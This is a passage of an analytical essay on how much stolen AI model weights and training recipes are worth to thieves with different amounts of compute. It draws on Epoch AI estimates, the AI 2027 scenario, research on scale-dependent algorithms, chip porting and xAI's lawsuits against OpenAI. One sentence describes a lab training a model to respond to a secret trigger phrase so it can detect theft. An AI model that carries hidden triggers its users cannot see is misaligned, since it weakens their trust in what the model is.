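Providing short answers takes much less compute than running agents. Epoch AI estimates that Google writes about 130 million tokens a second across all its products. Matching that with a model like Kimi K2.6 and short inputs would take a little over 300 racks, which a medium-sized state could plausibly buy if it had access to the chips. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used coding agents as heavily as engineers at Meta or Apple do, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. With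 the longest inputs, even 200 million would take about 19,000 racks. Epoch AI also finds that the number of tokens people use is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them is growing only 3.4-fold, so a thief would have to compete with everyone else for chips.

### Stolen researchers

People worry most that a thief would use stolen weights for AI research. Banerjee gives the example of a future model that a lab keeps for its own staff and that makes its research five times as fast. A country that stole the model could speed up its own research by the same factor and might overtake the leader. Labs already rely on models for research. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, had been doubling roughly every month.

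Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version of this fear in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that stealing GPT-4's weights without its recipe would do little for China, but that stealing weights would matter enormously once models became far more capable. In his worst case, China would steal a model able to do the work of an AI researcher just before such models set off an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI at ever greater speed. China could then automate its own research immediately, even if it had been far behind, and the American lead would disappear. Both countries would race on with no time for safety precautions.

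Aschenbrenner writes that the stolen model would be all China needed, but this is true only if China also has the chips to run the automated researchers and test their ideas. He thinks it might, and that it could even build more data centres than the United States because it can supply the power more easily. His warning is therefore about a thief that has a lot of compute or soon will.

AI 2027, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in April 2025, tells a similar story about a thief with less compute. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, leads the field, and its Chinese rival is DeepCent. China's leaders believe they may get only one chance to steal OpenBrain's weights, so they have to choose between stealing the current model, Agent-1, and waiting for a better one. They wait and steal Agent-2 in February 2027, which can triple the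 speed of OpenBrain's research on algorithms.

By August 2027 China has 10% of the world's AI compute, almost all of it working for DeepCent. American companies have 70%, including OpenBrain's 20%. DeepCent is using Agent-2 and has trained it further, but it progresses only half as fast as OpenBrain, mainly because it has less compute. OpenBrain has also built a better model in the meantime. Its AI now speeds up research on algorithms to 25 times the pace of humans working alone, while DeepCent's speeds it up to 10 times that pace.

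These shares are guesses, but they are not far-fetched. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, and finds that OpenAI has been growing faster than the industry as a whole. The timing is less certain. Kokotajlo and colleagues changed their model in July 2025, which made their median date for an AI that can replace the best human programmers a year and a half later.

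The scenario also shows why running the copies is easier than running the experiments they design. In June 2027, OpenBrain uses 6% of its compute to run 250,000 copies of its next model, Agent-3, and 25% for the copies' experiments. A thief with a tenth of OpenBrain's compute could run as many copies of a stolen Agent-3 by using 60% of its chips. The other 40% would equal 4% of OpenBrain's compute, so the copies would have less than a sixth as much compute for experiments. If the thief divided its chips as OpenBrain does, it would have 25,000 copies and a tenth as much compute for experiments.

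Running more copies of a stolen AI researcher doesn't make up for a lack of compute for experiments. In the AI 2027 scenario, when OpenBrain first runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, they can do as much programming as 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed, but they make research on algorithms only four times as fast. The scenario's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading lab will use 5% to 10% of its compute to run AI researchers, about 35% for their experiments and another 20% to generate training data. To get the full benefit of a stolen AI researcher, a thief would need its own compute for all three.

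China steals weights only once in AI 2027, and the scenario's creators later explained that this was a close decision. They thought OpenBrain and the American government could quickly make another theft much harder and slower. They also thought a second theft would gain China too little, because it was only two or three months behind throughout 2027. If a theft took three months to prepare and carry out, China would have nearly caught up with the stolen model by then. One person who commented on a draft disagreed and thought China would probably have stolen a later model as well.

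A two-month gap matters more when the leader is moving faster. At 25 times the normal speed, OpenBrain makes about four years of ordinary algorithmic progress in two months. DeepCent, at 10 times the normal speed, would need five months to make the same progress. By that measure a second theft would still have been quite valuable, which may be why the decision was so close.

### The free model as the baseline

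The closer free, open models come to matching closed ones, the less stolen weights are worth. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found in June that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January. In October, Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months for cyber capabilities, so a thief who wants to find software flaws has more reason than most to steal weights. Epoch AI's overall index suggested a wider gap in general ability in May, when it rated Kimi K2.6, then the best open model, about level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released nine months earlier.

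The difference may be smaller still after counting the compute used for inference. If the stolen model needs nearly four times as much compute per token, the thief could instead let the free model think nearly four times as long. By Ord's rule of thumb, that is worth about 2.5 times as much pre-training. Effective compute at the frontier grows roughly fifteenfold a year, or about 2.5 times in four months, so the free model could do about as well as the stolen one on the same chips. This estimate rests on a rough rule and a guess about OpenAI's costs, and it applies only to tasks where longer thinking helps, such as mathematics and programming. A nine-month gap would be worth more than sevenfold, too much to make up this way.

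If open models keep following at the same distance, a newly stolen model will also lose its advantage over free ones in four to nine months, unless the thief can improve it. Some benefits of using it can last much longer, such as a new training method that a state finds with its help. A company that uses the model to run a chatbot has to find another one. Research therefore loses the least value when open models catch up, although it also needs the most compute besides inference.

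### Which compute makes weights more valuable

Weights and inference compute can be complements, just as recipes and training compute can. Let I be the thief's inference compute, q the value of one finished task and c the compute it takes, with s for the stolen model and f for the free one. If there are always more tasks to do, the gain from stealing is

gain = I × (q_s / c_s − q_f / c_f)

If the stolen model uses four times as much compute per task but its work is worth only twice as much, the bracket is negative and the thief does better running the free model. But if the free model can't do the task at all, q_f is zero, and weights and inference compute are complements because each extra chip raises the gain from the theft until the thief runs out of tasks. The intelligence service with a few programs to search may run out of tasks after a rack or two.

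Training compute makes stolen weights less valuable, because it improves the model that the thief could train for itself. The same chips can often be used for both training and inference, so adding chips has opposing effects on the value of stolen weights. The thief with the most to gain has plenty of chips for inference but can't train a comparable model, perhaps because its clusters are small and scattered or its own recipe is poor. A thief with a single rack gets a bigger improvement over anything it could train itself, but has far fewer chips to run the stolen model on.

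## Whether a stolen recipe works on a smaller cluster

In the worked example, the victim's recipe multiplied every thief's compute by four, however small the thief's cluster was. This overstates how well the recipe works for small thieves, because a leading lab develops its recipe for very large runs on its own chips, and some of its methods do little on a small cluster. But the example also ignores the compute a thief saves by stealing the lab's results. The thief can skip some of the many experiments the lab ran to find the recipe and use its chips for training instead.

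### Why some methods need a large run

A training method is scale-dependent if its benefit grows with the size of the training run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the example of mixture of experts, a design that splits parts of a network into many sub-networks and runs only a few of them on each token. The method would make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10^25. Davidson invented both efficiency figures for illustration, like all the specific numbers in the essay.

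Methods need scale for different reasons. The best-measured one is that some designs reduce error more steeply as compute grows. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that a transformer's error, above the floor that no model can get below, falls in proportion to compute raised to the power of −0.093. Tenfold compute therefore removes about 19% of it. Suppose an older design has an exponent of −0.071, so that tenfold compute removes 15%. The newer design's advantage, measured as the factor by which the older one needs more compute to match it, is then

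advantage = constant × C^(0.093/0.071 − 1)

which doubles with every tenfold increase in C. A researcher with a small cluster could easily miss the difference between 19% and 15%. Over five tenfold steps it makes the newer design's advantage about 35 times as large.

Another reason is that a rule that works well for small runs can work poorly for large ones. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more text, which the Chinchilla finding corrected two years later. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the two rules are about equally efficient at the sizes Kaplan's team tested, but that the Chinchilla rule is more efficient at larger sizes. By 2023, using the Chinchilla rule in a typical notable run was equivalent to having 3.7 times as much compute. A thief with a tiny cluster who had stolen the Chinchilla rule before publication would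 have gained almost nothing.

Some methods solve a problem that small models don't have. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs. When it appeared in 2019, researchers tested it mostly on models too small to run short of memory, so it looked unimpressive. It became important once models grew.

Reinforcement learning may need scale for another reason, according to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*. The training strengthens whatever the model did when it succeeded, so a model that almost never succeeds has little to learn from. Several researchers have found that small models stop improving much earlier than large ones. Forethought considers this suggestive but says nobody has measured how the benefit grows with compute, as researchers have for pretraining.

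A large lab's recipe can also omit methods that would help on a smaller cluster. Forethought cites a paper which found that data filtering, or removing poor text before training, helps with little compute and does harm with enough of it. If that is right, a lab with a huge cluster would leave filtering out of its recipe, and a thief with a small cluster who copied the recipe exactly would miss the benefit.

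### Evidence from eleven years of recipes

Ho and colleagues estimated that better recipes made language models 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which methods this came from. They began with a small transformer, changed one component at a time and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error. Most changes raised the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements they tested, including the switch from the LSTM (the older design that transformers replaced) to the transformer, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9 in small runs. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a factor of 21.7.

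That shortfall matters to a thief who gets only part of a recipe. If the gains from different methods overlap, the first few provide most of the benefit, so half a recipe could be worth more than half of the whole. Milgrom and Roberts found the opposite in factories, where practices depended on each other. Both patterns probably occur in AI training. Small improvements to the network seem to overlap, while settings such as the learning rate have to match the rest of the system.

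Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of different sizes to see which gains grew with compute. They compared a modern transformer, a "retro" transformer without four improvements made after 2017, and an LSTM. The modern and retro transformers improved at almost the same rate as compute grew, so the later improvements helped about equally at every size. The LSTM fell further behind as compute grew. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a high level of error, which takes little compute to reach, and 29 times as efficient at a lower one. The researchers estimated that the advantage was about 77 times at the scale of 2017's models.

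They extended the same lines to a run of 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for 2023, and found that switching from LSTMs to the first transformers gave a 352-fold gain. Adding the Chinchilla correction, the smaller improvements and an assumed doubling from mixture of experts brought the gain they could explain to 3,360-fold. The two scale-dependent changes made up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. In a run of 10^16 operations, all the algorithmic progress since 2012 might give a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain that ten years of better chips would provide. They concluded that developers with more compute gain more from new algorithms.

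These numbers are uncertain for several reasons. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million weights, a tiny fraction of what leading models have. Epoch AI calls it heroic extrapolation that an earlier version of the study drew conclusions about runs of 10^23 operations from runs of at most 10^18. Gundlach and colleagues say that better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap, since few researchers have tried to scale one up. They also did not vary the training data. Epoch AI thinks better data may explain much of the progress, partly because models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute.

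### The part of the recipe that is still secret

The transformer and the Chinchilla rule are public, so a thief in 2026 doesn't need to steal them. A stolen recipe's usefulness on a smaller cluster depends on whether the methods that labs still keep secret are scale-dependent, and there is much less evidence about those methods.

Gundlach and colleagues explain why progress looks so different depending on the starting point. If mixture of experts makes transformers more efficient by a constant factor of two, a series of ever larger transformers that use it gets about 63% more efficient each year compared with LSTMs. The same series doesn't get more efficient compared with ordinary transformers, because the factor stays at two. A thief starts from its own recipe, which already includes transformers, so most of the measured scale dependence is irrelevant to the theft.

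Some of the newer methods seem to depend on scale. Forethought doubts the constant factor of two for mixture of experts and cites two other studies. One found a sevenfold gain at 10^22 operations and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20, and in both the gain kept growing with compute. The two estimates differ on the gain at a given scale, so neither is a good guide to the exact multiplier for a thief with little compute.

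Other methods work at any size. Josephson and colleagues tested three of them together on a model with 165 million weights: normalising the numbers inside each layer, a better way to represent word order, and a faster implementation of attention. The combination was equivalent to using about 3.5 times the compute. Josephson compares this with the transformer's gain of 10 to 50 times at large scale, and concludes that anyone can get small gains but big ones need compute. Unlike Gundlach and colleagues, Josephson's team tested only one size of model, so we can't tell from its results how any method's gain changes with scale.

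### The 5-unit thief again

Suppose the stolen recipe is four times as efficient as the thief's own in a 100-unit run, the size the victim used, but less efficient in smaller runs. The 5-unit thief in the example would then lose some of that advantage.

Davidson's illustrations suggest two rates for the decline. In the mixture-of-experts example, the gain falls from 4 to 1.1 over a 100,000-fold reduction in compute, or by about 23% for each tenfold reduction. Davidson also describes how a company could correct its own estimate of progress. It trains a model with new methods on 3 × 10^25 operations, and its old methods would have needed 10^26 to match it, an apparent gain of 3.3. If it had used the new methods on last year's budget of 10^25, the old methods would have needed only 2.5 × 10^25 to match the result, a gain of 2.5. At that rate the gain falls by nearly half for each tenfold reduction.

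The faster rate is close to the one measured for the transformer. According to Epoch AI, the earlier version of the study by Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 6.3 times at 10^15 operations to 26 times at 3 × 10^16, or about 2.6-fold for each tenfold increase. No measured method in language models has mattered more, so it is pessimistic to assume that a recipe's whole gain halves at each step.

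| Thief's compute | Own recipe | Gain is always 4 | Gain falls 23% per tenfold reduction | Gain halves per tenfold reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.4 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 14 | 8 |
| 10 | 10 | 40 | 31 | 20 |
| 25 | 25 | 100 | 86 | 66 |
| 100 | 100 | 400 | 400 | 400 |

In the pessimistic case, the recipe gives the 5-unit thief 8 units of effective compute instead of 20. For that thief, the stolen weights are then worth 50 times as much as the recipe instead of 20 times. The 1-unit thief gains nothing from the recipe.

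Davidson concludes that scale dependence matters little for forecasts of AI progress, because companies probably measure their gains every few months, when their training runs have grown only a little. It matters more in a theft, because the victim's run can easily be 10 or 100 times the size of the thief's, and the correction for scale grows with that difference.

A stolen recipe may lose less of its value on a smaller cluster if the thief also has the victim's records, because they show which methods worked in small trial runs, much closer in size to the thief's own. The thief could then leave out methods that don't help a small model. A thief with only the final settings would have to identify those methods by experiment.

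### The experiments a thief can skip

Denain and Wu estimated that final training runs took less than a quarter of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). A stolen recipe contains the results of much of the remaining work. If MiniMax could skip all the remaining work, it could spend 4.4 times as much on final runs from the same budget, and Z.ai could spend about eight times as much.

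Experiments can be worth proportionally more to a thief with a small budget, because learning something takes the same amount of experimentation whatever the budget. Suppose that finding the methods in the victim's recipe takes 40 units of experiments, whoever runs them. Suppose also that each thief normally spends four units on research for every unit it puts into its final run, a slightly higher ratio than MiniMax's.

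| Thief's total R&D compute | Final run before the theft | Experiments it can skip | Final run after the theft | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 times |
| 50 | 10 | 40 | 50 | 5 times |
| 500 | 100 | 40 | 140 | 1.4 times |

The thief with 500 units could have found the methods with less than a tenth of its budget, so the theft saves it little. The thief with 50 units would have had to use its entire research budget. The thief with the smallest budget could never have found them, so it gains the recipe as well as the four units it would have used searching for them in vain.

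Labs' spending suggests that experiments aren't quite a fixed cost. If they were, a lab with a bigger budget would put a smaller share into them. OpenAI had a far bigger R&D budget than MiniMax but put a larger share of it into work other than final runs. Labs seem to use extra compute to run more and bigger experiments, and the more they do so, the closer a stolen recipe comes to saving every lab the same share of its budget.

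There is also little sign so far that copying lets poorer labs cut their research. Denain and Wu expected a lab that follows others to use more of its compute on final runs, because it can learn what works from papers, rumours and the outputs of better models. MiniMax, which Anthropic has accused of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train on, fits this expectation, with the highest share for final runs of the three. Z.ai's share, however, is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider estimates for three companies, with wide margins of error, too little evidence either way. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes from the same figures that too little leaks between labs to remove the need to use compute on experiments, and that copying is unlikely to make up for a tenfold gap in compute.

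A stolen recipe should save a thief more R&D spending than rumours do, because it comes with working code and a record of failures. It can't save all of it, because part of that spending goes to generating synthetic data, which the thief would also have to generate unless it stole the data. A thief that stops experimenting also stops improving its own recipe, so the saving lasts only until the stolen recipe is out of date, unless the thief steals a newer one.

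The thief must also be able to use the compute it saves on experiments for a single training run. If its experiments ran on scattered clusters, it might have to train for longer on its largest one. Epoch AI sees economic reasons not to train for more than about nine months. Training for nine months instead of three would triple the compute, but the field's progress in the meantime would cancel most of the gain.

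### What it costs to discover a method

How much compute a thief saves by stealing a good recipe depends on how much it takes to discover one. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute used for the experiments in the original papers behind 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The transformer experiments took about 4 × 10^19 operations on a single machine with eight chips. Grok 4's training run used more than ten million times as many operations. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations, although some of those needed a lot of hardware for a short time to test methods for spreading a model over many chips.

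Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under a cap on compute. They could still have developed about half with no more operations than it took to train GPT-2, or with no more than eight H100 chips. This suggests that even a thief with very little compute could discover much of a recipe by itself, so stealing the recipe would save it little.

Barnett's totals are too low, however, because they leave out failed attempts, later tests at larger scale and unpublished work, including closed labs' private research. A scale-dependent method can take little compute to invent but a lot to recognise. Josephson argued that the largest advances needed a lot of compute "to develop and validate". A critic replied in the LessWrong discussion of *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that researchers had first developed the three largest at tiny scale. Barnett's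 figure for the transformer supports the critic on development, but results from Gundlach and colleagues support Josephson on validation, because the transformer's advantage in their smallest runs was a small fraction of what it later became.

Discovering new methods also takes more compute each year. In Barnett's data, excluding methods that took negligible compute, the operations used to develop a new method grew 2.53-fold a year and the hardware grew 2.14-fold. If these trends continue to 2028, the median new method will take 10^24 operations and about 1,000 H100s. A lab with 1,000 H100s running at 30% of their peak speed would need 39 days to develop one. Developing 27, the number in Barnett's list that took more than negligible compute, would take it almost three years, while a lab with 100,000 H100s would need ten or eleven days. Stealing the methods would therefore save the smaller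 lab far more time.

Barnett thinks researchers short of compute would adapt by running smaller experiments, stopping unpromising ones sooner and looking for methods that suit small models. They would then need less compute than this calculation implies, and a recipe they found themselves might fit their cluster better than a stolen one.

### A recipe for someone else's chips

According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, a technique's value to a thief depends partly on its transferability, meaning how easily it carries over to other models and hardware. Many of the thieves people worry about use different chips from the victim's. The difficulties of switching chips are best documented in China, where the government has pushed AI companies to replace Nvidia's chips with Huawei's Ascend line.

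Moving a recipe to different chips can fail, as DeepSeek found with its R2 model. Chinese regulators encouraged the company to switch to Huawei's Ascend chips after it released R1 in January 2025. According to the Financial Times, as reported in The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*, DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run on Ascend even with Huawei's engineers on site, and it delayed the model. A thief would start from a worse position, because DeepSeek's staff already understood the recipe they were moving.

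The problems are mostly in the software between the method and the chip. *Intern Lumina U2* (2026) describes a model that reads and generates images and ran entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. The paper reports that a single added command redirected most of the code from Nvidia's software to Huawei's. But the developers had to rebuild the fast version of the mixture-of-experts step, because the original used a programming language for Nvidia-style chips. They also had to reorganise how the model used memory, since each chip's memory limited the length of text they could train on. Both jobs are small compared with discovering mixture of experts, but a stolen recipe would not include them.

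*TrainBridge* (2026) describes a similar experience moving five smaller training programs to Ascend. The researchers first got each program working and then looked for ways to make it faster. For a well-known exercise in training a small language model, they required the new version to reach the same error after the same number of training steps as the original. A method can therefore give the same results on new chips but run more slowly. A recipe that saves operations but runs at half speed on the thief's chips loses half its value, at least until someone tunes it.

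Moving to Huawei chips has become easier since the R2 failure. The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips* (April 2026) reported that Huawei said DeepSeek had used its chips for part of V4-Flash's training. In June, Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, still described Chinese chipmakers as succeeding with inference but struggling with training. At the end of September, DeepSeek released versions of several of its low-level programs for Huawei's Ascend chips. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, now call Huawei's software mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2028 or even 2027. DeepSeek reportedly plans to train its next model, V5, on Ascend, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

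Some labs change the model to suit the chips instead. *China Telecom trains 285B AI with Huawei chips* (Radar Digital) reports that China Telecom's researchers redesigned the architecture of a model with 285 billion weights so that it would train quickly on 8,192 Ascend chips. *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports that MiniMax redesigned everything from the architecture to the hardware for its M4 model, and that its founder called limited computing power the biggest constraint. Labs like these have already adapted their recipes to the hardware they own, so if they stole a recipe, they would probably take individual ideas from it and keep the rest of their own system.

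A thief therefore has the most trouble adapting a recipe to its hardware when its chips are unfamiliar and it has few engineers. A thief with a small cluster of ordinary Nvidia chips has hardly any of this trouble, since much of the software works the same way on a hundred chips as on a hundred thousand.

### Months of delay and knowledge nobody wrote down

In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI assumes that training a model with a copied recipe would take about three months. At the recent growth rate of roughly fifteenfold a year, the effective compute behind the leading labs' best models almost doubles in that time. This delay is no worse for a thief with a small cluster than for one with a large cluster, provided the model it trains is correspondingly small.

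A thief should still be much faster than an honest imitator. A small team of academics nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release with limited information. Several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, some of them with several times less training compute. These imitators first had to work out what to do. A stolen recipe would have spared them most of that work, but they would still have needed the training run.

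Time spent adapting the recipe is a more serious problem, because the recipe's advantage shrinks in the meantime. If the thief's own recipe would have improved sixfold a year, three months of adapting cuts a fourfold gap between the two recipes to about 2.6-fold, and six months cuts it to about 1.6-fold. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a technique also loses its special value when someone else discovers it, which can take weeks or years.

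Some of what a lab knows is not written down. In the ChinaTalk interview, the historian Chris Miller asked whether algorithmic improvements are like recipes that anyone can copy or depend on experience that is hard to pass on. Lennart Heim pointed to ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. Thieves have stolen ASML's intellectual property, but blueprints are not enough, because new staff learn from experienced technicians and through repeated test runs. Heim thinks such experience may matter less in AI because the field is much younger.

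A stolen AI recipe may depend less on unwritten knowledge than a stolen chipmaking process does, because much of the recipe is code, and a thief can run code without understanding why each line is there. Chipmaking has no equivalent, since a blueprint doesn't operate the machine. The youth of AI as a field is not a strong reason by itself, because a young field may not have written its knowledge down yet.

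A thief with a smaller cluster can't run the stolen code unchanged, and judgement matters more once the settings have to change. Gundlach and colleagues had to find a new learning rate for each size of model. They also found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer with one older training algorithm when each step used more than 128 examples, though others have since got good results from that algorithm with the right settings. An experienced researcher would know which settings to try first, while a thief would have to use compute to find out. A stolen recipe therefore saves the fewest experiments for the thief whose cluster differs most from the victim's.

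### A tenth and a hundredth of the victim's compute

Combining these effects requires a guess about the saving on experiments, because nobody has measured it. In this example, the victim uses 100 units of compute on its final run, one thief uses 10 and another uses 1. Each thief uses four times as much compute on other research as on its final run. The example pessimistically assumes that the recipe's gain halves for each tenfold reduction in the size of the run. The table shows the factor by which the theft multiplies the effective compute of each thief's model.

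| Research compute that the theft frees for training | Thief with a tenth of the victim's compute | Thief with a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 times | 1 time (no gain) |
| A quarter | 4.9 times | 2.5 times |
| Half | 8.4 times | 4.2 times |

The thief with a tenth of the compute probably has a net gain of about fourfold, as in the simple example, or somewhat more. Saving a quarter of its research compute would make up for the loss from scale dependence. Spending three months adapting the recipe to other chips would reduce the gain to about threefold. A thief of this size has enough staff and chips to adapt the recipe, and its final run is big enough for many scale-dependent methods to show some benefit.

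The thief with a hundredth of the compute would gain less than fourfold unless it saved half of its research compute. It is also the thief least likely to save that much, because it has to find new settings for a run a hundred times smaller than the one the recipe was for. Both thieves do better if the stolen methods depend less on scale. If the gain fell by 23% per tenfold reduction in compute, saving half of the research compute would give the larger thief a gain of 10.5 times and the smaller thief a gain of 8 times. Even then, the smaller thief's model would have an effective compute of about 8.

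The savings on experiments reduce the weights' advantage over the recipe much more for the thief with more compute. In the simple example, the weights were worth ten times as much as the recipe to a thief with a tenth of the victim's compute. If that thief can use half of its research compute for training, the recipe gives it an effective compute of 84, and the weights are worth a little under five times as much. For the thief with a hundredth of the victim's compute, the weights are still worth almost a hundred times as much as the recipe. Both thieves would do better to download the free model, which has an effective compute of 200, than to train with the stolen recipe.

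## What a rival with equal or greater compute gains from recipes

A rival that can match the victim's training runs can use a stolen recipe to get ahead of the victim, while stolen weights can at most bring it level. A thief with a tenth or a hundredth of the victim's compute is in a very different position.

### Nothing lost to scale

The victim developed its recipe for runs of 100 units, so a rival that can also do a 100-unit run loses none of the recipe's benefit to scale. If the rival has 300 units, scale-dependent methods might help it even more than they helped the victim. If the two rates of decline used for smaller thieves are extrapolated upward, a fourfold gain at 100 units becomes 4.5-fold or 5.6-fold at 300. The victim has never done a run that large, so the rival would have to test the recipe at that size before trusting it.

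Leading labs also build similar models. Miles Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, gives the example that different companies use transformers with some kind of mixture of experts. A method from one leading lab should therefore need less adapting at another leading lab than at a small lab with unusual hardware. Leading labs also have the data and engineers that a recipe requires, which most thieves lack.

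### A method outlives the model it came with

Suppose the victim and the rival each have 100 units of compute, the victim's recipe is twice as efficient, and the rival's compute grows fivefold a year. For simplicity, suppose the rival's own recipe doesn't improve. In the first year, stealing either the weights or the recipe gives the rival an effective compute of 200. A year later, the rival can train a model with an effective compute of 500 using its old recipe or 1,000 using the stolen one, while the stolen model is still at 200. The weights are now useless to the rival, but the recipe still doubles its effective compute, and will do so until the point when the rival would have found the same methods itself.

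Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that a thief who obtained reinforcement learning from human feedback before its publication would have had an advantage that compounded across every later generation of models. The advantage would have recurred in each generation, but a method that doubles the value of each model doesn't quadruple the value of the next one. The advantage compounds only if better models bring the rival more customers, data or research, which they may well do.

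The method's history complicates the example. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2017 paper as its public description, but OpenAI's paper on using it to make language models follow instructions came out in 2022. A thief who had the idea before 2017 would have had no good language models to use it on. By the time the idea was very valuable, it was public, and the secret part was how to make it work well on a large model. A thief would have had to steal working code and experience, which are harder to pass on than the idea.

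### Why a method is easier to hide

A company with customers can't easily sell access to a stolen model because, as Banerjee pointed out, the owner could train the model to react to a secret phrase, then try the phrase on the rival's product. A stolen method has no such mark, since the rival trains its own model and can say that its researchers had the same idea.

*The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, by Sarah Tishler of the American law firm Beck Reed Riden, explains how hard it is to prove otherwise. In an ordinary case, a salesman might take a customer list to a competitor, which then starts calling the customers. When the secret is a way of training models, the evidence is inside the defendant's systems, and a court won't let the plaintiff look there without a plausible case. Even the developers can't fully explain how a given input produced a given ability.

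Courts accept indirect evidence of theft. In 2019 a federal court in California granted the self-driving company WeRide an injunction against a competitor founded by its former chief executive. The competitor had shown advanced driving abilities ten weeks after an employee left WeRide, and WeRide's expert said nobody could have developed them independently in that time. An AI lab could try the same argument, but labs release new abilities so often that a sudden improvement rarely looks suspicious.

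Stolen code is easier to trace than stolen ideas. Tishler cites a case in which a competitor's software had the same odd bugs as the original, which suggested wholesale copying. A careful rival would therefore take the method and write its own code, giving up some of the speed that made the theft attractive.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that outsiders can easily notice and reproduce the idea of a reasoning model, while a subtle training trick may leave no trace. The methods a rival most needs to steal are therefore usually those whose theft is hardest to prove.

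### xAI's lawsuits

If compute-rich firms want each other's recipes, we should expect their disputes to be about methods. The best-documented example is xAI's accusation against OpenAI. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had trained Grok 4 in the largest known training run, and OpenAI had more than a million chips.

xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, in August 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), xAI alleged that Li took secrets about its Grok models to bring to OpenAI, and that he admitted this in writing with a criminal lawyer present. Li declined to answer many of xAI's questions, citing his constitutional right not to incriminate himself. His lawyers said that federal prosecutors were investigating him.

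In September 2025 xAI also sued OpenAI, which it accused of recruiting its staff to get at its secrets. Beck Reed Riden lists what xAI said it had lost:

- Grok's source code and architecture, including methods for training, fine-tuning and safety
- designs for the clusters that run its models
- ways of building and cooling data centres
- business information such as product plans and suppliers' prices

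The list does not include model weights. Nearly everything on it is know-how, although the data-centre designs and business plans are not part of the training recipe.

xAI also gave a motive that fits the case for recipes. ARY News' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* reports its claim that OpenAI was "lagging" in reinforcement learning and post-training, which Li understood, and knew that its next ChatGPT update could not compete with Grok 4 on complex reasoning. On this account, a company with plenty of compute wanted a method that would close one particular gap. It is xAI's account, and OpenAI denies it.

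The reports give no price for the methods. In its complaint against Li, xAI stressed how much AI as a whole would be worth, which is little help in valuing one engineer's files. It also mentioned the roughly $7 million Li received for xAI shares shortly before leaving. PPC Land quotes court filings in which xAI said it had helped with one of the sales because it valued Li's work and wanted to keep him. The sum is a rough sign of what a lab will pay to keep someone who knows its methods, but it also reflects what the lab will pay for skill.

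The courts have not decided whether anyone used xAI's methods. In September 2025, Judge Rita Lin issued a temporary order that kept Li from working at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that its files had been deleted, and OpenAI withdrew its job offer. Tishler says the order included a finding that xAI was likely to succeed against Li. That finding is preliminary and does not address OpenAI's conduct.

Judge Lin dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI twice. OpenAI argued in its *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025) that xAI had not alleged that OpenAI itself acquired, used or knew about the secrets. Lin agreed in February 2026. NC Lawyers Weekly (2026) quotes her as saying that xAI alleged no facts indicating that OpenAI had induced the theft, or that the former employees used the secrets after joining OpenAI. She let xAI try again, then dismissed the new version for good in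 June. According to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), she held that xAI had not shown that OpenAI pushed Li to reveal anything, or that its engineers knew he might have done so. She considered it routine to ask job candidates about their past work.

These rulings were about what xAI had alleged, so they leave open whether any secret reached OpenAI. xAI also didn't get to search OpenAI's systems for evidence. MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026) reports that in August xAI asked the Ninth Circuit appeals court to overturn the decision, saying it sets an "impossibly high bar". xAI's separate suit against Li was still going in June, according to Raed's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*.

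A few lawsuits can't show what rivals prefer to steal. Departing engineers have easy access to code and documents because they work with them every day, but few need direct access to the weights. Companies also sue only over thefts they notice, so a lab that took another's weights and used them quietly would not appear in these cases.

### A recording device at OpenAI

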